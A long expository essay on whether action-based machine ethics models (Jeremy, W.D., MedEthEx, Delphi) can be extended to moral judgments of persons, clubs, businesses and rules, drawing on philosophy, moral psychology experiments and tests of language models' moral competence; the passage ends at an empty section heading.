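# Moral judgment of persons, clubs and businesses, and whether action-based models of machine ethics can be extended to it

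## What moral judgments can be about: acts, persons, groups and rules

A moral judgment appraises something by moral standards. Many of these judgments concern acts, such as that it was wrong to read her letters or that it would be right to return the wallet. But people also judge things that are not acts, as when they call a neighbour cruel, a club unfair, a business corrupt or a law unjust. The difference matters in machine ethics, the field that tries to equip computers to make moral judgments. An action-based model in this field is a program that takes a situation and one or more possible acts and returns a moral verdict on the acts. If such a model never made a mistake, what moral judgments would it still be unable to make?

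Moral judgments can be about persons, groups and rules as well as acts, but these other judgments may all reduce to judgments of acts. A cruel person may simply be someone who does enough cruel things, and an unfair club may be one whose members treat people unfairly. In that case, a flawless action-based model already supplies all the moral information needed, and the other judgments only require adding up acts. Alternatively, judgments of persons, groups and rules may rest on facts that no list of right and wrong acts contains. Deciding between these views requires distinguishing what a judgment is about from what the judge claims about it, and ordinary talk tends to confuse the two.

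### The things that people judge

A moral judgment's object of evaluation is what the judgment is about. An act is something a person does, or deliberately doesn't do, on a particular occasion. Character is a person's lasting dispositions to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways. This definition follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, which describes a virtue as a disposition so well entrenched that it differs in kind from a habit like drinking tea. Psychologists use a slightly weaker definition, and in *Moral Character*, Goodwin and Landy (2025) require only that the dispositions be fairly consistent across situations and over time. On either definition, character includes what a person notices and feels, so two people could have the same record of conduct but different characters.

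A group is a number of people connected by a tie such as membership or employment. An institution is a public system of rules that defines roles, rights and duties. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), the philosopher John Rawls called much the same thing a "practice", and his examples include games, rituals, parliaments, markets and systems of property. A club and its admission rule are therefore different objects, because every member could be replaced while the rule stayed the same, and the existing members could vote to abolish the rule.

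A moral agent is a being whom others can hold to account, and a moral patient is a being whom others can wrong. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. An admission rule is neither, since nobody can reproach it or wrong it, yet people often call such rules unfair and seem to mean something by it. So people can judge more things than they can hold to account. People disagree about whether an organised group is itself a moral agent, alongside its members.

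### What people claim about them

In *Ethics*, the American philosopher William Frankena (1973) gave the textbook version of the main distinction, between what he called deontic and aretaic judgments. We make a deontic judgment when we call an action or a kind of action right, wrong, obligatory or a duty. We make an aretaic judgment when we call a person, motive, intention or trait good, vicious, saintly or despicable. The term comes from the Greek word for excellence. "I ought not to escape from prison now" is deontic, and "My grandfather was a good man" is aretaic. Frankena insisted that the two kinds differ both in what is judged and in what is said of it. He also thought that "good deed", properly used, means that the deed had a good motive or good consequences, which is a different claim from its being right.

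Verdict words are less closely tied to particular kinds of object than Frankena's outline suggests. People call both a soldier and an attack brave. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a dispute about which use comes first. For Aristotle, an act is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous disposition, while others start from the single desire or act. "Just" has an even wider range. Rawls observed that it applies to practices, particular actions and persons, with connected but not identical meanings. A verdict word therefore does not show what kind of object is being judged, and a model that had learned to apply "just" to acts would not thereby have learned to apply it to rules.

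It helps to separate four kinds of verdict:

- A deontic verdict is a judgment that something is required, permitted or forbidden.
- An evaluative verdict ranks its object as good or bad, often in richer words such as "cruel" or "corrupt". Philosophers call such words thick, because they describe and appraise at once; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives "callous", "boorish", "just" and "brave" as examples.
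- Blame holds a particular agent to account for something.
- A verdict of justice concerns how rights, burdens and benefits fall among people.

Frankena classed both "You deserve to be punished" and "Her character is admirable" as aretaic judgments. But an admirable woman can still deserve blame for one careless afternoon. Or suppose a nurse injects the wrong drug because the hospital stores two drugs in identical bottles. The outcome is bad, the nurse may be both careful and blameless, and the storage rule is a poor one. Someone who knew only that she gave the wrong drug could judge the outcome, but not the nurse or the rule.

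The philosophers disagree more deeply about institutions. Frankena classed "Democracy is the best form of government" with "That is a good car" as a judgment of nonmoral value, because he thought such things generally cannot be morally good or bad. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, called justice the first virtue of social institutions and held that people must reform or abolish an unjust law however efficient it is. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because Rawls allowed that institutions have other virtues, such as efficiency, and a person could call democracy the best form of government on those grounds without judging whether it is just. But Frankena's outline has no obvious place for the sentence "this constitution is unjust", unless one rewrites it as a claim about what legislators or citizens ought to do.

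Rawls would have resisted that rewriting, or at least would not have started there. In 1958 he called the sense of justice that applies to practices the basic one, and expected the senses that apply to acts and persons to follow from it easily. Aristotle's view of virtue is similar in structure. On both views, judgments of acts are derived from judgments of something else, so an action-based model would have the order backwards even if its verdicts on acts were correct.

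### Malle's four classes

Psychologists took up the same subject because of a problem of measurement. In *Moral Judgments*, Bertram Malle (2021) collected the different questions that researchers had asked participants under the name "moral judgment". Some asked how bad a behaviour was, some whether it was permissible, some how much blame the agent deserved, and some how immoral the agent was. Results from one question could not safely be applied to another. Malle proposed four classes of moral judgment, which differ in their usual object, the information people draw on and their social function.

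| Class | Typical object | Information that people use | Main social function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation ("bad") | Anything | Behaviour and outcome | Tracking violations, starting a search for more information |
| Norm judgment ("forbidden") | An intentional act that nobody has yet performed | The act | Teaching, persuading, affirming norms |
| Wrongness judgment ("morally wrong") | An intentional act that someone has performed | The act and the agent's mental states | Declaring a violation, reminding others of the norm |
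| Blame | A person's intentional act, or unintentional behaviour together with its outcome | Outcome, causality, intentionality, mental states, preventability | Criticising the agent, regulating future behaviour |

Evaluations are the fastest moral judgments. Brain recordings show a response to moral stimuli within 300 to 600 milliseconds, though Malle grants that these first responses may not be specifically moral. Breaking one's own leg is bad, but breaking someone else's is also morally wrong because it intentionally violates a moral norm. Norm judgments correspond to deontic verdicts. They guide action, so people usually make them before the act and treat them as all-or-nothing. Malle tested the all-or-nothing claim against a large corpus of American English, where "bad" appeared 216 times more often in phrases of degree ("how bad", "pretty bad") than in categorical ones. For "permissible"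 and related words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5.

People consider an agent's reasons when they judge whether an act is wrong. In Malle's example, a father's hurting his daughter seems wrong until one learns that he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Blame requires more information, which people tend to look for in a fixed order. They first ask whether the agent caused the event, and then whether he or she acted intentionally. If so, they consider whether the agent's reasons justify the act. If not, they ask whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and had an obligation to do so. People can therefore blame someone for an accident, but it is hard to judge an accident in terms of wrongness. "How wrong was what happened?" is an odd question, and Malle found no instance of its opening words in the corpus.

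The evidence that these are four separate judgments is uneven. In one experiment on a theft of clothing, people rated the theft's badness differently depending on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but their ratings of its wrongness stayed the same. In a 2015 experiment by Malle, participants considered a runaway train that someone could switch to another track, which would save several people but kill one. Asked before the person acted, 65% called switching permissible. Of those told afterwards that the person had switched, 49% called it wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Two other research teams, however, found hardly any difference between ratings of wrong, forbidden and blameworthy. Malle suspects that their wording hid the difference, since they asked about finished acts and used rating scales throughout.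 In 2021 he conceded that nobody had yet run the full comparison. The evidence that blame differs from the other judgments looks stronger, because several studies found blame more sensitive to outcomes than wrongness or permissibility. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise conclude that judgments of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character depend to different degrees on what an agent had in mind and on what resulted.

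An action-based model mainly makes the kind of judgment in the second row of the table. It can also make the kind in the third row if its description of the situation includes the agent's reasons. Judgments in the fourth row already require facts about a particular person's causal role, knowledge and opportunities.

Some of the judgments in the opening question do not appear in the table. Malle discussed character under the heading "Almost moral judgments". He described a character judgment as an inference from a morally significant event to a stable feature of the person, prone to the same errors as other inferences about personality, such as reading too much into thin evidence. Four years later, Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, listed character judgments among the moral judgments and placed them at the complex end, with blame. This change of label matters less than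 the direction of the inference. In both versions the judge infers character from events, and can be wrong about the person even when every event is correctly described.

The four classes cover rules less well. Judgments in every class measure something against norms that are taken as given, so there is no separate class for the judgment that a norm is itself unjust. That judgment could count as an evaluation, since people can evaluate anything. But Malle thinks people can offer less justification for evaluations than for the other classes, beyond pointing to some good or bad feature, and someone who calls a club's rules unfair can usually argue the point at length. This is a minor fault, because the framework is for reactions to norm violations and Malle set judgments about values aside from the start. Still, it means that the best-known classification of moral judgments in psychology gives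 institutions little coverage.

### A treasurer, a rowing club and a bakery

Three invented cases put the difficulty in concrete form.

Ruth, the treasurer of a club, hands in money that she could have kept. Any decent action-based model would easily reach a verdict on the act, but it is harder to tell what the act reveals about Ruth. An honest treasurer would have handed the money in, and so would a dishonest one who feared an audit or wanted the members' trust for later use. Praise for her seems to depend on which she is. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) argue that praise, more than blame, works like a judgment of whether someone is a good person, and report that people withhold it even from exceptionally generous acts when they suspect self-interest.

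A rowing club admits only applicants whom two members sponsor. Members sponsor their friends, and no outsider ever gets in. Sponsoring a friend is an innocent act, and the members may never have decided to keep anyone out. The people outside may still say that the club is unfair, and it is unclear whether their complaint is about the members, the club or the sponsorship rule. Rawls warned that principles fit for a society's constitution and main economic arrangements may not work for the rules of private associations, so one cannot simply borrow a theory of just institutions to settle the question.

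The third case is a bakery with three directors. They vote separately on three premises: that the allergen test is reliable (p), that the label is adequate (q) and that the supplier is trustworthy (r). The bakery sells a loaf only if each premise gets a majority. The directors vote as follows.

| | Test reliable (p) | Label adequate (q) | Supplier trustworthy (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No |
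| Director B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bakery's three directors vote separately on whether to trust the supplier, the label and the test for a loaf. Director A distrusts the supplier, B the label and C the test, so each premise passes by two votes to one, although no director accepts all three. The bakery sells the loaf, and customers are harmed. They have a grievance, which they might direct at the individual directors, at the bakery, or at the voting rule that allowed the sale even though every director doubted one of the premises.

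## How action-based models of machine ethics reach a verdict

An action-based model is a function that takes a situation *s* and a set of acts *A*, and returns either the permissible members of *A* or an ordering of them from best to worst. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have built a formal framework for moral theories around a similar function. In the bakery case, *A* might contain selling the loaf and holding it back. The directors, the company and its voting rule may all appear in *s*, and the right answer may depend on them. But they are not members of *A*, so the model cannot return a verdict on them.

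The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built several early programs of this kind. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) gave a practical reason for choosing an action-based theory: it gives a machine a principle to follow, while other kinds of theory don't clearly specify the correct act in a dilemma. They wanted a theory that is consistent, covers every dilemma, can be followed and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons added that they were concerned with how machines behave. These are good reasons for using an action-based theory to guide a machine's conduct, but they don't show that verdicts on acts would be enough for a machine whose job was to judge people.

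### Jeremy and the sum of pleasures

The program Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, applies hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory, the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The user enters an act and the name of a person it affects, then chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure for that person and one of three levels of likelihood. The program converts the levels of pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each act, and returns the act with the highest total. If two acts tie, it returns both.

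Suppose that the money Ruth could have kept would pay for two junior members to go on a trip. She would rather like to have it, and the trip may or may not go ahead. A user might enter these estimates:

| | Ruth | First junior | Second junior | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand the money in | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Keep it | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.6 |

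Jeremy returns "hand the money in". But if the money would send only one junior on the trip, handing it in scores 0.2 and keeping it scores 1.1, so the program recommends theft. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, show no favouritism and consider every act on the list. They gave the theory up because most ethicists think it permits violating individual rights whenever the total is higher. Their example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

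An honest Ruth would feel some satisfaction at handing the money in (+1) and feel terrible about keeping it (−2). With two juniors, the totals become 2.8 and −2.6. The program still returns the same act, and the margin is much wider only because Ruth's feelings about the two acts have changed. Her honesty affects the sum in the same way as a fondness for trips would. The inputs that Anderson and colleagues describe include the person who acts only as one of the people affected. Jeremy would therefore give the same verdict on selling the bakery's loaf whether one director decided to sell it or three directors voted on it.

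### From weighted duties to a learned principle

W.D., the second program, takes its name from the philosopher W. D. Ross. In 1930 Ross proposed a list of prima facie duties, which are obligations that a person should try to satisfy but that a stronger obligation can override. There are seven:

- fidelity (keeping promises and agreements)
- reparation (making amends for past wrongs)
- gratitude (returning favours)
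- justice (treating people as they deserve)
- beneficence (doing the most good)
- nonmaleficence (doing the least harm)
- self-improvement

According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), the user of the program W.D. rates how far each act satisfies or violates each duty, and W.D. picks the act with the highest weighted sum.

Suppose again that only one junior would benefit. Keeping the money might score −2 on fidelity, because Ruth agreed to look after the club's funds, and +1 on beneficence, because it would give her pleasure. Handing it in might score +2 on fidelity and 0 on beneficence. With equal weights, handing it in wins by 2 to −1, and Ruth's pleasure no longer decides the matter. Several of Ross's duties also depend on the past, as when somebody deserves something or is owed a favour because of what happened earlier, whereas Jeremy's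 inputs cover only future pleasures. Both programs take in a situation with some possible acts and return one of them. Jeremy leaves out the past because of the theory its builders chose, and a program in the same format could include it by using a different theory.

The weights in W.D. are difficult to find. Ross supplied none, and told people to use their intuition when duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, by declaring that the duty that supports it is the most important. By 2006 they had also concluded that no fixed set of weights could express how duties relate to each other. Their next program, MedEthEx, learned a principle from cases instead.

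MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each act gets a score on three duties. For nonmaleficence and beneficence, the scores run from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). For respect for autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if it is based on enough understanding and is sufficiently free of pressure from other people, pain, or passing fears.

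The team trained the program on four cases. The table gives the correct act's score minus the other act's score, so a negative number means the duty counts against the correct act.

| Patient refuses | Correct act | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. A drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
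| 3. Chemotherapy that would add some months, having persuaded himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Cases 1 and 3 alone show why weights fail. The three duties have weights *n*, *b* and *a*, all positive. To get case 1 right, autonomy must outweigh the other two duties, so 3*a* must be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*. To get case 3 right, 2*n* + 2*b* must be greater than 2*a*, so 4*n* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Then 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive. Given these scores, a program like W.D. would get at least one of the two patients wrong whatever weights its builders chose.

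MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples for which a statement is true and examples for which it is false. Here the statement was that the first of two acts is ethically preferable to the second. The four cases served as the true examples, and the same cases with the acts swapped round served as the false ones. The program arrived at four conditions, any one of which is enough to make the first act preferable:

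- its lead on autonomy is at least 3
- its lead is at least −1 on nonmaleficence, −3 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy
- its lead is at least 1 on nonmaleficence and −2 on autonomy
- its lead is at least 3 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy

For example, a patient outside the training set might refuse a drug that would prevent severe harm and make her life somewhat better, because she has confused it with another drug. Trying again scores +2, +1 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting scores −2, −1 and +1. Trying again leads by 4, 2 and −2, which satisfies the third condition, so the program returns "try again". If she instead fully understood the drug and refused it on settled principle, accepting would score +2 on autonomy rather than +1. That one-point change lowers the lead of trying again on autonomy to −3, and none of the conditions holds. When the program compares the acts in the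 opposite order, accepting leads by 3 on autonomy, which satisfies the first condition, so the program returns "accept" even though the harm is as severe as before.

In English, the learned principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues reported that four examples were enough to cover all 18 possible cases of this dilemma. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because training case 1 alone settles half of them. In those nine cases the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and training case 1 is the one in which accepting it would cause the most harm and lose the most benefit. If accepting is right there, it must be right in the other eight. The correct answers came from a book by two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist,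 and the team acknowledged that the method can learn a principle only where experts agree.

MedEthEx judges what a health worker does to a patient, always by comparing two acts. Before the program can begin, the health worker must establish whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is a difficult judgment about a person. An interface helps by asking questions about the case, but the health worker still has to answer them. The Andersons later put the same principle into EthEl, an elder care program that applies it to its own acts, deciding when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to notify an overseer of a refusal.

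### What the builders asked for

Marcello Guarini also published a learned model in 2006, but his was a neural network, which adjusts numerical connections during training and does not produce a readable rule. He trained it on cases of killing and of allowing someone to die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, with descriptions that included the agent's motive and the consequences. After training, the network gave plausible answers to new cases. Guarini was testing particularism, the view that no general principle captures which features matter morally in every situation. His result supported it only in part, because he concluded that people still seem to need principles when they revise their earlier judgments. Like Jeremy, the network classified acts, but because its inputs included motives, it could distinguish a mercy killing from a killing for money even if the consequences were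 the same.

Tolmeijer and colleagues tried to find every system of this kind, and selected 49 papers describing 48 machines. They sorted the papers by contribution. Some papers covered how to represent moral knowledge in a computer, and some how to choose the elements of a model. Others described machines that judge an act as acceptable or unacceptable, or on a scale from very ethical to very unethical. The largest group described machines that choose an act, then carry it out or pass the choice to a human. Only about 15% of the papers described machines that judge acts and leave the action to people. More than half of the papers evaluated their machines informally or not at all, so for many of these machines there is little evidence that the verdicts were good.

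The survey contains no category for machines that judge persons, clubs or rules. This is limited evidence that no such machines exist, because the search looked for systems whose main focus was ethical behaviour and the survey defined "judgment" as judging an action, so a program that rated people's characters could have been left out. It is more telling that none of the 48 machines used pure virtue ethics, which starts from the properties of an agent, although a few combined it with other theories or offered it as one option among several. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that virtue ethics is hard to implement because it concerns characteristics rather than actions or consequences. They also observe that nobody can tell whether a machine or a human is virtuous just by watching what it does, since the reasons behind the acts have to be clear.

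Some of the surveyed systems were designed to produce something other than a simple verdict about which act to prefer. SIROCCO, which Bruce McLaren built for engineering ethics, took a new case and returned the provisions of a professional code and the past cases that seemed most relevant, for a human to reason from. A system by Berreby and colleagues recorded which events an act had caused, to support reasoning about responsibility.

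A builder can fix these omissions without changing the format, by adding an input. MedEthEx had no duty of justice, but the team planned to add one. Jeremy had no place for motives, but Guarini's network did. The output is still a verdict on an act, though, and no extra input will make a function that returns members of *A* return a verdict on Ruth. A model could have full information about her motives as input, and could rank handing in the money out of fear as a worse act than handing it in out of honesty. To reach the conclusion that Ruth is dishonest, someone would have to change the output, or write a second procedure that draws an inference about her from the model's verdicts.

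A model can include a business without evaluating it. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a way to store the moral outlook of a person or a business so that a machine could reason from it. In their example, a runaway train will kill five people unless a track-management system diverts it towards a single worker. The machine reasons on behalf of the train company. If the company is a utilitarian, the machine switches the track because fewer people die. If the company is an egoist, the machine also switches, because five deaths would bring worse headlines than one and hurt profits more. If the company's outlook is Kantian or based on the Ten Commandments, the machine does nothing. The company's outlook can change the verdict on the act, but the machine never evaluates the company itself, even when the company weighs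 deaths by their effect on its profits.

### Delphi

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that took ordinary sentences as input and needed no table of scores. Jiang and colleagues (*Delphi*, 2021) trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments about everyday situations. It could judge a described situation with a phrase such as "it's wrong", agree or disagree with a moral claim, or say which of two descriptions was more acceptable. Human raters accepted up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model without this training.

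Delphi's format was looser than that of the earlier programs. Users could describe anything in free text, and a phrase like "it's wrong" could follow any description, including descriptions of things the model had no sound way to judge. Delphi's training had mostly concerned conduct, but members of the public soon typed in kinds of people, and the first public version ranked some of them above others by race and sex. Jeremy could not have made this mistake, because it could output only acts that a user had entered.

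In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat and colleagues (2021) audited Delphi and objected to the idea of automating moral judgment in this way. A collection of judgments describes what certain people think, but when a machine returns them as verdicts, they start to look like instructions about what is right. A single answer also hides the disagreement among the people whose judgments went into it, and leaves it unclear who is accountable if the answer is bad. Talat and colleagues wanted machine ethics to focus on present and near-future uses of technology, with more openness and democratic control.

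The complaint about hidden disagreement seems right, and it would also apply, probably with more force, to a version of Delphi trained on millions of opinions about people's characters. The Andersons avoided the problem by using only cases on which experts agreed, which is one reason MedEthEx covered a single dilemma while Delphi attempted nearly everything.

### Tests of language models

General-purpose language models have since removed the need to build a special program to get a moral verdict. They can discuss Ruth, the rowing club or the sponsorship rule as readily as any act, so the format no longer limits what they can judge. Researchers have had to work out how to tell whether the answers are good.

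Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complained that existing tests mostly checked whether a model predicted the expected verdict, and used scenarios in which the morally relevant facts were already on display. They assessed five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- weighing their importance
- explaining what reasons those features give
- combining the reasons into a coherent judgment
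- recognising when information is missing

Two experiments compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers. The first used the usual kind of ethical vignette, and the models generally did better than the non-experts on several of the five abilities. The second used new scenarios with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than people.

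The reversal also matters for the older programs, Jeremy and MedEthEx, which never had to find the relevant facts because a person had already turned the situation into ratings. If much of the difficulty lies in noticing what matters, then reaching a correct verdict from those ratings shows only a small part of moral skill. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but the criticism of the easier tests does not depend on which models were tested.

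The ability to recognise missing information would be especially useful for judging people. Ruth handed in the money, and a judge may need to know nothing more to call that act right. To decide whether she was honest, a competent judge would also want to know what she does when there is no audit.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. They propose a programme of testing and identify three obstacles to it. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations that shift with context, and people around the world who use the same model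 disagree about morality. The paper recommends tests that try to catch a model relying on the wrong considerations, alongside tests that look for positive evidence that it relies on the right ones.

In tests like these, researchers judge a model by its verdicts on what someone in a story does or should do. They want to know whether the model has a lasting ability, but they must infer it from individual answers. A model may give the right answer by imitation, much as a treasurer may hand in the money because she fears an audit. Counting correct answers can't rule this out, so researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the answers change for the right reasons. A few researchers have begun to ask language models directly for verdicts on persons and organisations, but a model can pass or fail a general test of moral competence on verdicts about acts alone.

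## How people judge persons and companies

People sometimes rate one act as more wrong than a second act, but think the second act reveals worse character. Psychologists call this an act-person dissociation, and have found it in some of the pairs of acts they have tested. It shows that people don't judge a person only by adding up their judgments of his acts. If they did, then of two men who each did one bad thing, the one who did the worse thing would always seem the worse man.

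### A worse act and a worse man

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, gave 68 undergraduates a story about two men who learn that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One man beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Participants compared the men on seven-point scales, where scores below the midpoint of 4 counted against the man who beat the woman and scores above it counted against the man who beat the cat. They judged beating the woman to be the more immoral act, with an average score of 3.04. But they judged the man who beat the cat to be a slightly worse person, with an average score of 4.47 on questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic and which was more likely to help the homeless. About three quarters of the participants showed this reversal individually.

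In a second experiment, 273 adults each read about only one of the two men and rated either the wrongness of the act or the man's character from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning worse. Beating the woman scored 80 and beating the cat 73, but the man who beat the woman scored 51 on character and the man who beat the cat 61. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on seeing the two men side by side. Rarity doesn't seem to explain it either. Students in the first experiment thought beating a cat was less common than beating a woman, but those who thought so most strongly did not judge the man's character more harshly.

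Participants rated one man's act as more wrong than the other's, yet judged him the better man. A program that received only the verdicts on the two acts could not reproduce these judgments of the men by treating a worse act as a sign of a worse man. But the participants had only a short description of what each man had done. The experiments therefore count against deriving character from verdicts on acts, and leave open whether it can be derived from facts about acts, such as who the victim was.

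Tannenbaum and colleagues defined a judgment of a person as an evaluation of the person's overall moral worth, but the character questions in their second experiment covered only empathy. Participants rated how sadistic and cruel each man was and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. If they had rated how far each man could be trusted with a partner, the man who beat his girlfriend might well have been judged the worse person.

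In 2009 John Thain, the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, drew widespread scorn for having spent $28,000 of company money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. His yearly pay of $83.1 million had caused far less outrage. To find out why, Tannenbaum and colleagues, in their third experiment, asked 81 adults to compare two candidates for chief executive. One wanted a salary of $2 million. The other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000, which came as cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with his portrait. Participants rated the two men against each other from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring the cheaper candidate.

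| Rating of the cheaper candidate | Cash | Marble table | Table with portrait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | 1.08 | 0.01 | −1.16 |
| Expected future behaviour | 0.54 | −0.15 | −0.80 |
| Preference for hiring him | 0.83 | −0.54 | −1.04 |

Hiring the cheaper man would save $960,000 in the first year whatever form his bonus took. When he asked for cash, participants preferred him to his rival, but when he asked for either table, they preferred the rival. Tannenbaum and colleagues write that participants also thought he had less integrity than his rival when he asked for the plain table, but the average they report is 0.01, which is a tie.

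Participants thought that asking for a table with his face on it revealed more about the candidate than asking for a high salary. This difference statistically accounted for about a fifth of the effect on how they rated him. They may also have worried, for practical reasons, that a man who wants such a table will waste money on other things. And a hiring preference is only partly a moral judgment.

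### The person-centred account

In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) generalize from results like these, arguing that people who seem to be asking whether an act is wrong are often asking whether the person who did it is good or bad. People treat the act as evidence and weigh it by its informational value, meaning how much it raises the probability that the person has some trait. An act has little informational value if the person could easily have done it for several reasons. Rare or extreme acts are more informative, as are acts that people decide on quickly or against their own interests.

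On this account, bad acts usually reveal more about a person than good ones, because people often have ulterior motives for doing good. So the members learned little about Ruth when she handed in the club's money, but they would have learned a good deal if she had kept it.

The account also predicts that an act can be right and still count against the person who does it. In one experiment that Uhlmann and colleagues describe, a hospital administrator must choose between buying equipment that will save many future patients and paying for an operation that one little boy needs. Participants thought that buying the equipment was the praiseworthy decision, but that an administrator who did so had worse character, apparently because he seemed to lack empathy. They still thought he was the better leader. In another experiment, participants thought that muttering an unheard racial slur about a coworker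 was less immoral than assaulting him, but a stronger sign of bad character.

People's judgments of an act and of the person who did it don't always differ. People judged short selling (betting that a share price will fall) almost exactly as they judged short sellers. Uhlmann and colleagues reply that this agreement doesn't show that the judgment of the act came first. Participants judged a man's defacing of a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. more harshly when they thought about his character first. The reply is fair, but it makes their account harder to refute, since agreement and disagreement between the two judgments can now both count in its favour.

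The experiments in which judgments of an act and judgments of character diverge are better evidence, although Uhlmann was an author of most of them, and Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledged relying heavily on Western participants. They establish that a judgment of character is more than a by-product of a judgment about an act. They fall well short of establishing that people are by nature "intuitive virtue theorists", for whom character matters most.

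### What people think companies can think and feel

The person-centred account is hard to apply to a company because character includes what someone notices and feels. People say that a company wants or believes something, but they might only mean that its staff do. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, tested this with 116 students and faculty at Yale. In one story, some members of a community association want punk music at an event and cannot stand classical, while others want classical and dislike punk. The association settles on classic rock. Some participants judged whether the association preferred classic rock, while others judged whether any of its members did, or whether each of them did.

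Across four stories of this kind, participants ascribed a preference, belief or skill to the group that they did not ascribe to any member. In four other stories, they ascribed an aim to all the members more readily than to the group. In one of these, the members of an organisation that opposes the death penalty set up a history society with exactly the same membership. So people do not simply infer a group's mental states from those of its members, at least when the story gives them reason to distinguish the two.

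The bakery resembles the first kind of story. None of its directors accepted all three premises about the loaf, yet customers might naturally say that the bakery thought the loaf was safe to sell. They might also pay less attention to what each director thought. Waytz and Young (2011) found that the more mind people ascribe to a group, the less they ascribe to its members. Participants also held a group more responsible for its collective actions when they ascribed more mind to it.

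People ascribe thoughts to companies more readily than feelings. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) reports four experiments in which participants thought that companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. They felt anger at companies that did wrong, but no sympathy for companies that were wronged. In one scenario, a crime bankrupted either a company or an entrepreneur. Participants sympathised more with the entrepreneur, partly because he seemed more able to suffer (Association for Psychological Science, *Are Corporations People, Too?*). Participants who had led companies ascribed more feeling to them, as did those who read about a humanised version of Google.

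People may see this lack of feeling in only one kind of company. Most early research used profit-seeking corporations, whose staff and goals both sound unemotional. When participants were instead given a description of a discount store whose employees readily showed emotion and wanted customers to feel cared for, they thought the store had a more human mind. They ascribed as much feeling to an organisation as to a person when its members and goals were emotional enough. They also forgave such organisations more easily and found their apologies more sincere. People may therefore ascribe more feeling to a rowing club full of friends than to a bank.

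Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan (2022) measured a broader idea, perceived personhood, by asking people to place organisations on a scale that ran from objects through plants and animals to humans. People rated the average corporation about as similar to a person as an ant is. Harper's Magazine (2022) printed some individual results, in which Amazon matched an ant, Pfizer a houseplant and Doctors Without Borders a dolphin. Organisations with more noticeable mental and moral traits scored higher, and people were more willing to grant legal rights and responsibilities to organisations that seemed more like persons. The same held for animals, so people may have no special way of judging the personhood of companies.

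Jago and Laurin (2017) found that people expect corporations to use rights harmfully more often than individuals would, and assign corporations more ethical responsibility as a result.

### From shared brain regions to shared reasoning

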